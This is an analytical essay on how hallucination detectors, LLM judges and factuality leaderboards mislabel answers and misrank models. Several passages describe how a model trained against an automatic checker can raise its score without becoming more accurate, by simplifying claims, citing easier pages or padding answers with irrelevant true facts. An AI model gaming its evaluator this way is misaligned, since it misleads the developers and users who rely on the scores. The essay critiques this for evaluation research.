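Many papers on hallucination detectors use no human labels. They count an answer as hallucinated if it shares too few words with a reference answer, then measure how well a detector predicts those labels. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) compared such labels with human judgements. Three annotators judged each of 200 answers that Mistral 7B had given to questions from Google searches (the NQ-Open dataset). The paper reported agreement with the annotators of 0.142 for ROUGE, a measure of word overlap, at its usual threshold of 0.3, and 0.723 for a GPT-4o mini judge.

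Those two figures, 0.142 and 0.723, are the values of Cohen's kappa for the counts below, not shares of matching labels. Kappa measures agreement and is 0 at chance and 1 when all labels match. The counts also fit the published precision and recall.

| Source of labels | Hallucinated answers flagged | Correct answers flagged | Labels matching the annotators' |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 67 of 70 | 100 of 130 | 48.5% |
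| Judge | 67 of 70 | 24 of 130 | 86.5% |

ROUGE and the judge both have a sensitivity of 96% and differ only in their false-positive rates, which are 77% for ROUGE and 18% for the judge. Janiak and colleagues reverse this in one passage, where they describe ROUGE as having high precision but missing hallucinations. They also chose the sample to include many answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed. This is a sensible way to study how ROUGE fails, but both would probably match human labels more often on ordinary answers.

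The false alarms come largely from the length of the answers. One model was asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, and it replied that Jane Austen wrote it and that it appeared in 1813. The reference answer is just "1813". When an answer of n words contains a one-word reference, its ROUGE score is 2/(n + 1), so any such answer of six or more words scores below 0.3 and counts as a hallucination.

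The paper's headline figure, a performance drop of up to 45.9%, describes hallucination detectors, not the models they check. The figure comes from perplexity, a measure of how low a probability a model assigned to its own words. On Mistral's NQ-Open answers, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.852 against ROUGE's labels and 0.584 against the judge's. The fall of 0.268 is 31% of the starting value, but Janiak and colleagues get 45.9% by dividing it by the lower score. Since 0.5 is chance, perplexity lost about three quarters of its advantage over guessing. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions, however, its AUROC rose from 0.733 to 0.789 when the judge's labels replaced ROUGE's.

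Janiak and colleagues also count refusals as hallucinations. In one of their settings, Llama declined to answer 924 of 4,150 questions, and these refusals made up more than a quarter of the answers they counted as wrong. Under this rule, a model that learns to say "I don't know" instead of inventing an answer does not count as improved.

When ROUGE supplied the labels, answer length alone predicted "hallucination" on Mistral's NQ-Open answers with an AUROC of 0.934, higher than any of the detectors. With the judge's labels, this fell to 0.634, but length remained competitive in some settings. When the prompt included example answers, the average length of ten sampled answers reached a mean AUROC of 0.713 for Mistral across three datasets, second only to semantic entropy at 0.732. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) confirms that ROUGE and many detectors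 share a bias related to length, but its length baselines ranked last when a judge supplied the labels.

Length can also be a real sign of error. If each claim independently has a 5% chance of being false, an answer with five claims has a 23% chance of containing an error, and one with thirty has a 79% chance. In one dataset in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, a model's hallucination rate rose from 0.27 in the shortest fifth of answers to 0.85 in the longest, although the detectors tested showed no consistent dependence on length. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a study of models that interpret chest X-rays, length alone predicted hallucination with an AUROC of 0.782, but the AUROC was only 0.449 on narrow questions whose answers are all short.

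Researchers can separate the two explanations by comparing answers that are alike in other respects. *The First Token Knows* (2026) tests a detector based on the model's confidence in the first word of its answer. On one dataset, controlling for whether the answer was correct almost eliminated the detector's correlation with answer length (from −0.16 to −0.02 for Llama). On another, most of the correlation remained (from −0.23 to −0.18). *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) divides answers into quarters by length and compares two detectors within each quarter, where length alone would provide little information. The better detector had an AUROC of at least 0.955 in every quarter.

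Developers need this kind of check before relying on a detector, because training often changes how much a model writes. If answers become shorter, scores from a detector that is sensitive to length will improve even if the remaining claims are no more accurate.

### Current judges and checkers

GPT-4o mini, the judge in both studies, dates from 2024. Newer judges' labels match human labels more often, especially when the question has a short, undisputed answer. In *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026), GPT-5-mini's labels matched those of human annotators on 99% of a sample of factual answers. The one mismatch was a wrong, off-topic answer containing the words "I don't know", which the judge misclassified as a refusal.

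In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), the same judge matched 95.3% of 1,853 human labels on TruthfulQA. It missed 0.46% of the wrong answers and marked 8.5% of the correct ones as wrong, typically because they were hedged or incomplete. The paper warns that this result does not show how accurate the judge is on long answers, which it graded without a reference answer or a search engine.

Automated judges agree with people less when they have to make finer distinctions. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge for two tasks. The judge's labels matched human labels on all 200 examples when it only had to tell a refusal from an invented answer, but on 85.8% when it had to assign one of three plausibility grades.

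*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tests models on facts about which published sources disagree, such as the year Frederick Douglass was born. The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, received the accepted answers and decided whether a model had given all, some or none of them. Its labels matched those of human annotators on 90% to 93% of answers from four frontier models.

*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) has the hardest of these tasks. Its judges rated faithfulness from 1 to 5 in four languages, including Upper Sorbian, which has about 25,000 speakers. On 108 held-out texts, Claude Opus 5 matched the human score exactly 70% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview 48%. But mismatches on a five-point scale are often small, and on a larger sample Opus was within one point of the human score in 89% of cases.

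In most of these tests, the judge compares an answer with a reference or a source, which is easier than checking a claim against the whole web. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested checkers on 621 claims from long research reports by AI agents. SAFE and VeriScore read only short extracts from search results, while the newer DeepFact-Eval retrieves whole documents and asks follow-up questions about each.

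| Checker | Model it uses | Accuracy | Supported claims wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | GPT-4.1 | 52.5% | 63% |
| SAFE | GPT-4.1 | 55.9% | 59% |
| DeepFact-Eval | GPT-4.1 | 83.4% | 12% |
| DeepFact-Eval | GPT-5 | 87.2% | 8% |

Sensitivity is roughly 80% for all four checkers, calculated from the published precision and recall. As with ROUGE and the judge, the better checkers are better because they raise fewer false alarms. SAFE and VeriScore often fail to find the evidence for a technical claim and then mark it unsupported. A model could therefore raise its score with these checkers, without becoming more accurate, by replacing technical claims with simpler ones that a search extract confirms.

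DeepFact-Eval's advantage may be somewhat inflated, because Huang and colleagues used its verdicts to revise the benchmark's labels. Experts reviewed each proposed revision, but any mistakes they shared with DeepFact-Eval would be scored as correct. DeepFact-Eval is also expensive, at $1.16 per claim with GPT-4.1.

### Errors in the human labels

All these percentages are calculated as if the human labels were correct. *Verify with Caution* (2025), an analysis of factuality metrics, lists this assumption as a limitation. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), two annotators decided whether sources supported a set of claims, and they agreed on 87.8% of the 49 claims that both labelled. If they were equally accurate and erred independently, each was right about 93.5% of the time, and even a perfect judge would match either of them on only about 93.5% of claims.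 The three judges in the study matched one annotator on 90% to 95% of claims and the other on 80% to 90%. The annotators labelled mostly different claims, so differences between the claims, as well as between the annotators, may explain the gap. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that the more lenient annotator accepted, and a stricter annotator might have flagged them too.

The rule for combining annotators' ratings also affects the labels. SummEval, a set of 1,600 news summaries, has ratings from three experts and five crowd workers for each summary. A widely used version keeps only the experts' ratings and counts a summary as free of hallucination only if all three gave it 5 out of 5. If each expert independently and wrongly gave 5% of faultless summaries a 4, this rule would label 14% of faultless summaries as hallucinated, while a majority vote would mislabel less than 1%.

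Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, re-examined disputed labels in SummEval and a smaller dataset. When GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same label but SummEval's differed, two human adjudicators sided with the models in 87% of cases. The adjudicators were two of the paper's authors, and they saw the models' reasons before deciding. When they could not agree, a vote over five labels, two of them from the models, decided the final label. This is good evidence that some SummEval labels are wrong, but the 87% probably overstates how many.

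*Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) searched 1,749 items from 14 fact-checking benchmarks for bad labels and found 117 mislabelled items (6.7%) and 159 ambiguous ones (9.1%). Some depended on background knowledge, such as whether "Red Devils" and "United" are the same football club. Correcting or removing these items moved MiniCheck, a small specialized checker, from second place to fifth. The true number of errors is probably higher, because people inspected only the 344 items on which at least one language model had convincingly disputed the label. The procedure could change a label only to match a language model's verdict, which may have favoured the large models that overtook MiniCheck. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that such errors spread when new benchmarks reuse items from old ones.

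Hiring experts does not solve the problem when the claims are difficult. Huang and colleagues recruited PhD-level specialists, each with at least one first-author paper in the area, and mixed 143 claims with known answers into their work. The specialists judged 60.8% of these claims correctly. Since 120 of them contained inserted errors, rejecting every claim would have been right 84% of the time. Most of the specialists' mistakes must therefore have been false claims that they accepted.

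Accuracy rose to 90.9% after the specialists spent three rounds reviewing an AI checker's verdicts and evidence. They corrected their own mistakes far more often than they adopted the checker's. This is a good way to improve labels, but it means they are no longer independent of AI checkers, so their agreement with a similar checker is weaker evidence that the checker is right.

### From single answers to a change in the model

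A detector's agreement with human labels on single answers limits how much its errors can distort a comparison between an old model and a new one. If the detector's labels differ from the human labels on 5% of each model's answers, each measured hallucination rate is within five percentage points of the human-labelled rate. A measured fall of more than ten points then guarantees that the human-labelled rate fell too. At 91% agreement, the fall must exceed 18 points. Much of the error will often be the same for both models and cancel out, so smaller improvements may well be real, but the agreement figure alone cannot confirm them. The guarantee also requires enough human labels on the new model's answers to estimate the agreement precisely.

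Item-level results can at least disqualify a detector or reveal a specific weakness. ROUGE has a J of only 0.19 on the counts from the study by Janiak and colleagues, so a ten-point fall in the true hallucination rate would lower the ROUGE-based rate by about two points. If GPT-5-mini judged answers with the error rates it had on TruthfulQA, a model that gives 20% wrong answers would have a measured rate of 26.7%. If the model stopped hedging but gave just as many wrong answers, and the judge then accepted every correct answer, the measured rate would fall to 19.9%.

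Kochelka and colleagues found this kind of bias in practice. They had nine models turn small sets of true or altered facts into sentences, to test whether models are less faithful to facts that contradict what they learned in training. On the same outputs, one judge, DeepSeek, scored the altered facts 0.177 points lower than the true ones on the five-point scale, while another, Kimi K3, scored them only 0.049 points lower. DeepSeek's scores alone would have supported a much stronger conclusion that the nine models are less faithful to altered facts. Yet DeepSeek had looked acceptable on the sample used to tune its instructions, where 81% of its scores were within one point of the human ones.

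Even the better judge, Kimi, was biased in favor of true facts. On the texts that people had also scored, its scores were more lenient than the annotators' by 0.35 points for true facts but by only 0.16 for altered ones. The difference of 0.19 is almost four times the effect that Kimi measured, so it is unclear whether the models were less faithful to altered facts at all. Kochelka and colleagues could detect this bias only because they compared Kimi's scores with human scores separately for each kind of text. A developer can do the same with answers from the old and new models, mixed together so that the annotators can't tell which model wrote which.

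## Whether the scores measure and rank whole models correctly

A checker's mistakes on single claims can cancel out in a model's overall score, as they did for the Anning biography. If the checker's scores are off by about the same amount for every model, it can still rank the models correctly. Where people have labelled the output of several models, researchers can test whether the mistakes cancel out and whether the scores are off by similar amounts.

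In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia tested five checkers from 2024: GPT-4-turbo, GPT-3.5-turbo and three small models from the MiniCheck family. The checkers decided whether source documents supported claims in 14 datasets with human labels.

### Equal accuracy, different claims

The two best checkers looked almost equally accurate. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B (Bespoke) had an average balanced accuracy of 77.4%, and GPT-4-turbo had 76.2%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of unsupported claims that the checker flags and the share of supported claims that it accepts. It equals (1 + J)/2, so the two checkers had a J of about 0.55 and 0.52.

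However, the two checkers often flagged different claims. Godbole and Jia divided the number of claims that both checkers flagged by the number that at least one of them flagged. If each flags 30 claims and they share 20, this overlap is 20/40, or 50%. The overlap was below 50% on five of the 14 datasets and below 65% on nine.

The overlap was lowest where few claims were unsupported, probably because of false alarms. If a checker with a sensitivity of 77% and a false-positive rate of 23% examined 1,000 claims, of which 200 were unsupported, it would flag 154 real hallucinations and 184 correct claims. More than half of its flags would be false alarms, and there is little reason to expect a second checker to raise the same ones. A developer who reads the flagged claims to learn what a model gets wrong will therefore see a different set of errors with each checker.

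Two equally accurate checkers can also produce very different measured rates. On ExpertQA, a dataset of answers to specialists' questions, GPT-4-turbo flagged 53% of the unsupported claims and 32% of the supported ones, while Bespoke flagged roughly 68% and 47%. J, the difference between the two percentages, is about 0.21 for both checkers. But their false-positive rates differ by 15 points, so their measured rates also differ by 15 points, whatever the true rate is. If 20% of a model's claims were unsupported, the measured rate would be about 36% with GPT-4-turbo and 51% with Bespoke. If two leaderboards use different checkers, a 15-point gap between a model on one and a model on the other may come entirely from the checkers.

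### From claims to whole answers

Many benchmarks report the share of answers that contain at least one hallucination, which can magnify a checker's errors. On summaries of broadcast interviews, all five checkers had a balanced accuracy between 68% and 72%, but three underestimated every model's error rate and two overestimated it. GPT-4-turbo underestimated a model's share of unsupported claims by up to 12.9 percentage points, but its worst error on the share of summaries with an unsupported claim was 29.8 points.

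The errors grow because a whole answer counts as wrong if even one of its claims is flagged. If each of an answer's n claims independently has a probability q of being flagged, the probability that at least one is flagged is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. Suppose 20% of claims are unsupported and the checker flags 8%, a gap of 12 points. For summaries of three claims, the true share with an error is 49% and the measured share is 22%, a gap of 27 points.

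False alarms, which distort the scores of good models most, grow in the same way. Suppose 2% of a model's claims are false, and a checker catches 80% of false claims but also flags 5% of true ones. It then flags 6.5% of all claims. If each answer contains ten claims, 18% of answers contain an error, but the checker flags 49%. When answers are very long, the share with an error barely changes as a model improves. With 50 claims per answer, halving the share of false claims from 20% to 10% lowers the share of answers with an error from almost exactly 100% to 99.5%.

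The checkers that underestimated errors in the interview summaries overestimated them on RAGTruth, a collection of answers based on supplied documents, so a developer can't assume that a checker always errs in the same direction.

### Close competitors

For a leaderboard, the order of the models may matter more than the exact rates. Godbole and Jia used eight datasets, each with output from six models, and compared the models in all 15 pairs. For each pair, they tested whether the human labels showed a statistically significant difference in error rate, then ran the same test on each checker's labels. On average, GPT-4-turbo got 26% of the pairs wrong and Bespoke 20%, either by finding a difference that the human labels didn't show or by missing one that they did. None of the five checkers reversed a significant difference.

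This is reassuring for anyone choosing between a good model and a poor one. It is weaker evidence about models of similar quality, because most pairs had no significant difference in the human labels, so there was no clear ranking for the checkers to reverse. Two versions of the same model, before and after training, will usually be similar in quality. Six models are also too few to reliably estimate the correlation between a checker's scores and the human ones.

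The size of the checker's error also depended on the type of model, which is a more serious problem. On RAGTruth's recent news articles, GPT-4-turbo overestimated the error rate by 7.3 points for small models, with about 7 billion parameters, but by only 0.8 points for GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. If a company replaced a small model with a large one, about 6.5 points of the measured improvement would come from the checker's error.

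Fixed error rates cannot easily produce this pattern. The overestimate is the share of all claims that are false alarms minus the share that are missed hallucinations:

p − h = f·(1 − h) − (1 − s)·h

If the checker's sensitivity (s) and false-positive rate (f) are constant, a model that hallucinates more should have a smaller overestimate, because the checker has fewer correct claims to wrongly flag and more hallucinations to miss. Small models usually hallucinate more, yet their overestimate was larger. The checker must therefore have had a higher false-positive rate or a higher sensitivity on their claims, and a change in either can make a falling score misleading.

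Wording may be part of the reason. In summaries and long answers, the checkers caught only about half of the unsupported claims that shared the most word pairs with the source, and they often rejected supported claims that paraphrased it heavily. Checkers that read long documents in pieces also tend to wrongly reject claims that combine information from distant passages. Training that makes a model copy more and synthesize less could therefore improve its score without making it more faithful.

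### Borrowing a correction from another model

If a checker is biased, a developer might measure its errors on one model and use them to correct the scores it gives other models. Godbole and Jia tried this with Bespoke on RAGTruth, using the human labels for one of six models to make the adjustment and then measuring the remaining error on the other five. The table gives the average error in the estimated hallucination rate, in percentage points.

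| Task | No adjustment | Correction for s and f | Adjusted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 |
| Summaries of recent news | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 |
| Answers to search questions | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 |
| Descriptions of businesses from Yelp data | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 |

The second column of numbers uses Rogan and Gladen's correction, h = (p − f)/(s − f), which made three of the four estimates worse. The formula is sound, but s and f were estimated on a different model, and dividing by s − f magnifies any error in them. The correction did worst when they came from GPT-3.5-turbo, which had the fewest hallucinations and so the fewest examples for estimating sensitivity. The average error on the CNN and Daily Mail summaries then rose from 4.5 points to 65.6.

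The researchers got better results with a simpler method. They adjusted the checker's threshold until its measured rate matched the human-labelled rate for one model, then kept that threshold for the others. The average error fell on all four tasks, although it could still be as high as 13 points for the Yelp descriptions.

### The cost of a wrong answer

Even when every label is correct, a model's rank depends on how the benchmark scores it for declining to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most benchmarks encourage guessing. These benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

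OpenAI illustrated the argument with two of its small models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations* reports that o4-mini seemed more accurate but was wrong 75% of the time, while the GPT-5 model abstained more and made fewer mistakes. The first three rows below give the split that OpenAI published with the paper, and the other rows are calculated from it.

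| Measure | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions attempted | 76% | 54% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 99% | 33% |
| Correct minus wrong, in points | −51 | −4 |

o4-mini leads by two points on accuracy but is far behind on every other measure. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, an abstention earns zero and a wrong answer loses k points. The two models tie when 24 − 75k = 22 − 26k, or k ≈ 0.04. So o4-mini is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about a twenty-fifth as much harm as a correct answer does good. That might be true in a pub quiz, but it is unlikely to be true of questions about medication.

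The GPT-5 model seems to have withheld mainly answers that would have been wrong. It attempted 48% of the questions, answering 22% of the total correctly and 26% incorrectly. If o4-mini had declined questions at random until it also attempted only 48%, it would have answered about 12% correctly and 36% incorrectly. By this report's definition, the GPT-5 model hallucinates less than o4-mini, even though it answers no more of the questions correctly.

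Subtracting wrong answers from correct ones is also flawed, because a model that declined every question would score zero and beat both. Kate Soule, who manages IBM's Granite models, told IBM that such a model would not be very useful. Benchmark designers therefore have to choose how heavily to penalize wrong answers, and no single penalty suits every use.

### Three leaderboards and their denominators

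Current leaderboards set this penalty in different ways, and they all call the result a hallucination rate. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) put 6,000 short, difficult questions to models without search tools and told them to answer only if confident. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) had models give long answers with citations over several turns of conversation. Vectara, a company that sells question-answering software, has models summarize articles and separately reports how many articles each model summarized rather than refused.

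| Leaderboard | Counted as hallucinations | Divided by | If the model abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience | wrong answers | questions without a fully correct answer | the rate falls |
| HalluHard, all topics except code | claims with a false or unsupportive citation | cited claims that the judge checks | nothing to count |
| HalluHard, code | answers with an invented package or function | all answers | the answer counts as free of error |
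| Vectara | summaries with unsupported content | articles the model summarized | the article drops out |

AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate, the fifth row of the SimpleQA table, is easy to misread because it can differ widely between models whose answers are about equally unreliable. When the benchmark launched, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26% and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, had 81%. But Haiku answered only 16% of the questions correctly, compared with 39% for GPT-5. Leaving partly correct answers aside, these figures imply that 58% of the answers Haiku gave were wrong, as were 56% of GPT-5's. Haiku's hallucination rate was much lower because it declined to answer far more often.

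The same denominator can make an improved model look worse. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right and 30 wrong, and abstains on 30. Its hallucination rate, which is wrong answers divided by wrong answers plus abstentions, is 30/60, or 50%. After more training, it correctly answers 10 of the questions it got wrong and 20 of those it abstained on, so it now has 70 right, 20 wrong and 10 abstentions. It makes a third fewer false statements, yet its hallucination rate has risen to 20/30, or 67%.

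Jackson and colleagues therefore rank models mainly by the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. At launch, a model that abstained from every question would have ranked fourth out of 36, although no real model came close to abstaining that often.

The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, drops questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower than on the original. In its standings from before the release of Claude Fable 5.2, a different model leads on each measure:

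| Rank | Net score (correct minus wrong) | Accuracy | Lowest hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Fable 5.1, 68% | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% |
| 2 | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 | Claude Fable 5.1 (lower setting), 67% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 11% |
| 3 | Claude Fable 5.1, 46 | Claude Opus 5.5, 66% | Command A+, 14% |

Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46, so it answered 22% of the questions wrongly, which is 69% of those it failed to answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon's figures work out to about 59% correct and 5% wrong, so it answered fewer questions correctly but gave less than a quarter as many wrong answers. Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, but it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly, because its net score was not in the top three.

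Artificial Analysis also includes these results in a general index of model ability. According to Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of that index and the non-hallucination rate 5%. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several of the judge models behind the index with GPT-5.6 Luna, and most models' index scores changed by less than a point. At the current weight, a ten-point change in a model's hallucination rate would change its index score by only half a point, so these small changes do not show that the hallucination scores were stable.

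### What web search changed

HalluHard's 950 opening questions cover law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. On every topic except programming, a judge built on GPT-5-mini looks up the sources the answers cite and reads them in full, including PDFs. A reference failure means the cited work does not exist or its details are wrong, and a content failure means the work does not support the claim. Either failure makes the claim count as a hallucination, even if the claim is true.

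The results for research questions show what happened when two of the models could search the web.

| Model | Reference failures | Content failures | All hallucinated claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 29.6% |

Search removed about four fifths of the reference failures in both models, but only 30% of GPT-5.2's content failures and 65% of Opus's. In percentage points, content failures fell at least as much as reference failures, because they were much more common without search. Content failures account for nearly all the remaining hallucinations. When the models hallucinate with search, they usually cite a real paper for a claim it doesn't support.

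A metric that only checked whether the cited works exist would give the two models with search nearly equal scores, 6.4% and 7.0%, with GPT-5.2 slightly ahead. But GPT-5.2's rate of hallucinated claims was 23 percentage points higher.

The judge is less reliable on content than on references. When Fan and colleagues tested it on roughly 120 claims from ten answers, it agreed with the consensus of two annotators on 97.0% of the reference labels and 87.9% of the content labels. If it agrees at that content rate on each model's claims, a measured fall must exceed 24.2 points to guarantee a real one. Opus's fall of 54 points is well above that threshold, while GPT-5.2's fall of 22 points is just below it but may well be real. Ten answers are also too few to show that the judge is equally accurate for both models.

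Part of Opus's lead may come from its choice of sources. Fan and colleagues report that Opus cites encyclopedias more often than GPT-5.2, which more often cites research papers. Many of those papers are PDFs that the judge could read but the models could not open from the search results. A model can lower its hallucination rate by citing pages that are easier to read, without becoming more careful with difficult ones.

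Search reversed the order of the two models. Averaged over all four topics, GPT-5.2-thinking had a lower hallucination rate than Opus without search (53.8% against 60.0%) but a higher one with it (38.2% against 30.2%). Although search lowered both averages, Opus's rate on programming questions rose from 25.7% to 29.0%, and GPT-5.2's on legal questions rose from 33.5% to 35.6%. The averages combine percentages of claims for three topics with a percentage of whole answers for the fourth, so they don't measure how often any particular kind of statement is false.

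### The same models on different leaderboards

Few models appear in comparable settings on more than one of these leaderboards, so any overall correlation would be very uncertain. Among those that do, some rankings clearly reverse. On AA-Omniscience, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a much lower hallucination rate than GPT-5, at 26% against 81%. On HalluHard, Haiku had the higher rate, at 79.5% against 64.8% for GPT-5 with reasoning switched on.

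Gemini 2.5 Flash also does well on one test and badly on another. Jackson and colleagues use its September 2025 version as an example of a model that knows a lot but has a high hallucination rate. But on the leaderboard in the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), which covers answers based on supplied documents, an earlier version had the lowest hallucination rate of the 12 models, at 6.26%. Both results are possible because a model can stick to a document it is given and still guess when it has none.

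Different opportunities to abstain probably explain much of the difference between AA-Omniscience and HalluHard results. Each AA-Omniscience question calls for one short fact, and the prompt includes an instruction to decline if unsure. HalluHard questions call for long answers, where results depend more on knowledge. Fan and colleagues also gave several models 350 short questions and found that the models abstained far more often than in long answers. A model that often abstains when asked for a single date may still include uncertain details in a long answer.

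In the same experiment, models often declined to answer questions about invented artworks and papers but guessed about real, obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that models guess about the obscure items because traces of them appeared in the training data. A benchmark built only from invented items could therefore show a low hallucination rate for a model that regularly makes up details about obscure real ones.

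Leaderboards differ on whether more capable models hallucinate less. On HalluHard, the hallucination rate falls with size within the Claude 4.5 family, from 79.5% for Haiku to 65.6% for Sonnet and 60.0% for Opus. AA-Omniscience found no reliable link between a model's general ability and its hallucination rate. Both results can be right, because greater knowledge helps a model support its claims but does not necessarily make it more likely to decline a question.

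Rankings can also change when the task stays much the same. Vectara's original leaderboard scored summaries with HHEM, a detector the company trained. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* explains that Vectara developed FaithJudge because existing detectors had limitations. FaithJudge gives a judge model examples of hallucinations that people have labelled, and its leaderboard adds question answering and descriptions of structured data. The new leaderboard puts DeepSeek's R1-0528, with a hallucination rate of 9.78%, ahead of OpenAI's o3-mini-high, at 12.52%. The original leaderboard had them in the opposite order. Vectara changed both the judge and the mix of tasks, so either could have caused the reversal.

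## Experiments that train a model to raise its factuality score

Two models on a leaderboard differ in many ways, so a gap between their scores can have many causes. Training experiments are more direct because researchers train one model to score higher with an automatic fact-checker and compare its answers before and after.

### A reward with three terms

Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters, on a reward based mainly on VeriScore. They first had the model write ten answers to each of about 3,000 questions and trained it to imitate the answer with the highest factual precision. Reinforcement learning on about 4,000 more questions followed. The model wrote four answers to each question, and training made the answers with an above-average reward more likely. The reward for an answer was

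F/(T + 1) + λ·log(1 + F) + μ·W

where T is the number of claims in the answer and F is the number that VeriScore finds supported. W is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much the last two terms matter. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

The first term is factual precision with 1 added to the denominator, which avoids division by zero when an answer contains no claims. This also lowers the score most for very short answers, since a single correct claim scores 1/2 and 50 correct claims score 50/51. The second term rewards detail with diminishing returns, so going from 0 to 10 supported claims adds as much as going from 10 to 120. The third term is meant to keep answers relevant and helpful.

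Chen and colleagues then trained the model with different combinations of these terms. The table shows averages over six long-answer benchmarks. The win rate is the share of questions on which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Terms in the reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
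| Original model | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision, relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone raised precision by 24.7 points and more than halved the number of unsupported claims. The answers also became more detailed, perhaps partly because of the extra 1 in the reward's denominator. But GPT-4o preferred them to the original answers only 43.5% of the time.

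Adding the detail term raised precision and detail further, but the win rate fell to 36.9%. In the answers, Chen and colleagues found more general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. In an extreme case from an early experiment, the model was asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

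When the relevance term replaced the detail term, precision was 23.1 points above the original model's, detail was 23% higher and the win rate was 54.4%. Chen and colleagues chose this version as their main model. Using all three terms with a small weight on detail gave 13% more supported claims than the main model, but precision was one point lower and the win rate was slightly lower. When the weight on detail was ten times as large, the win rate fell below 50% again. At that weight, an answer with 44 supported claims gets 0.38 for detail and at most 0.1 for relevance.

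The version with the highest precision did worst when its answers were compared with the original model's answers. The last two rows differ by only 0.1 points in precision, but the more detailed answers contain a third more unsupported claims (17.0 against 12.8).

However, irrelevant facts are not hallucinations. All five trained versions made fewer unsupported claims per answer than the original model, but their answers were less useful. The high score for the Leon Wildes answer is very weak evidence of how accurate the model is about him.

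### How independent the evaluation was

Chen and colleagues used two versions of VeriScore. During training, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct extracted and verified the claims, which took less than five seconds per answer instead of about two minutes. For the final evaluation, they used the original VeriScore with its two specialized models. They also switched the relevance judge from the original 8-billion-parameter Llama in training to GPT-4o in the evaluation.

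These changes make it less likely that the model merely learned the quirks of one checker. But both versions rely on the same kind of search results, so they probably share many errors, such as false alarms on technical claims, which a model could learn to avoid.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge this risk but report no human validation because of the cost. At the price Min and colleagues paid, checking 100 answers from each of the two models would have cost about $800.

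The researchers print one pair of answers in full, about Bellevue Hospital in New York. The original model listed the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine as a psychiatrist there and made up the name of the hospital's founder and the annual number of emergency visits. The trained model left all of this out. This is the kind of improvement one would want, but it is a single example that the researchers chose.

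### Rebuilding five methods

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, tried to reproduce this method and four others:

- FLAME trains a model on pairs of its own answers, teaching it to prefer the one with the higher factual precision.
- FactAlign labels whole answers and single sentences as desirable or undesirable, using SAFE's verdicts.
- KnowRL gives 2 points for a correct short answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, along with smaller terms for format and for facts in the reasoning.
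- FAITH estimates whether the model knows the answer, writes this estimate into the prompt, and gives a reward that depends on it.
- FactGRPO is their name for the method of Chen and colleagues.

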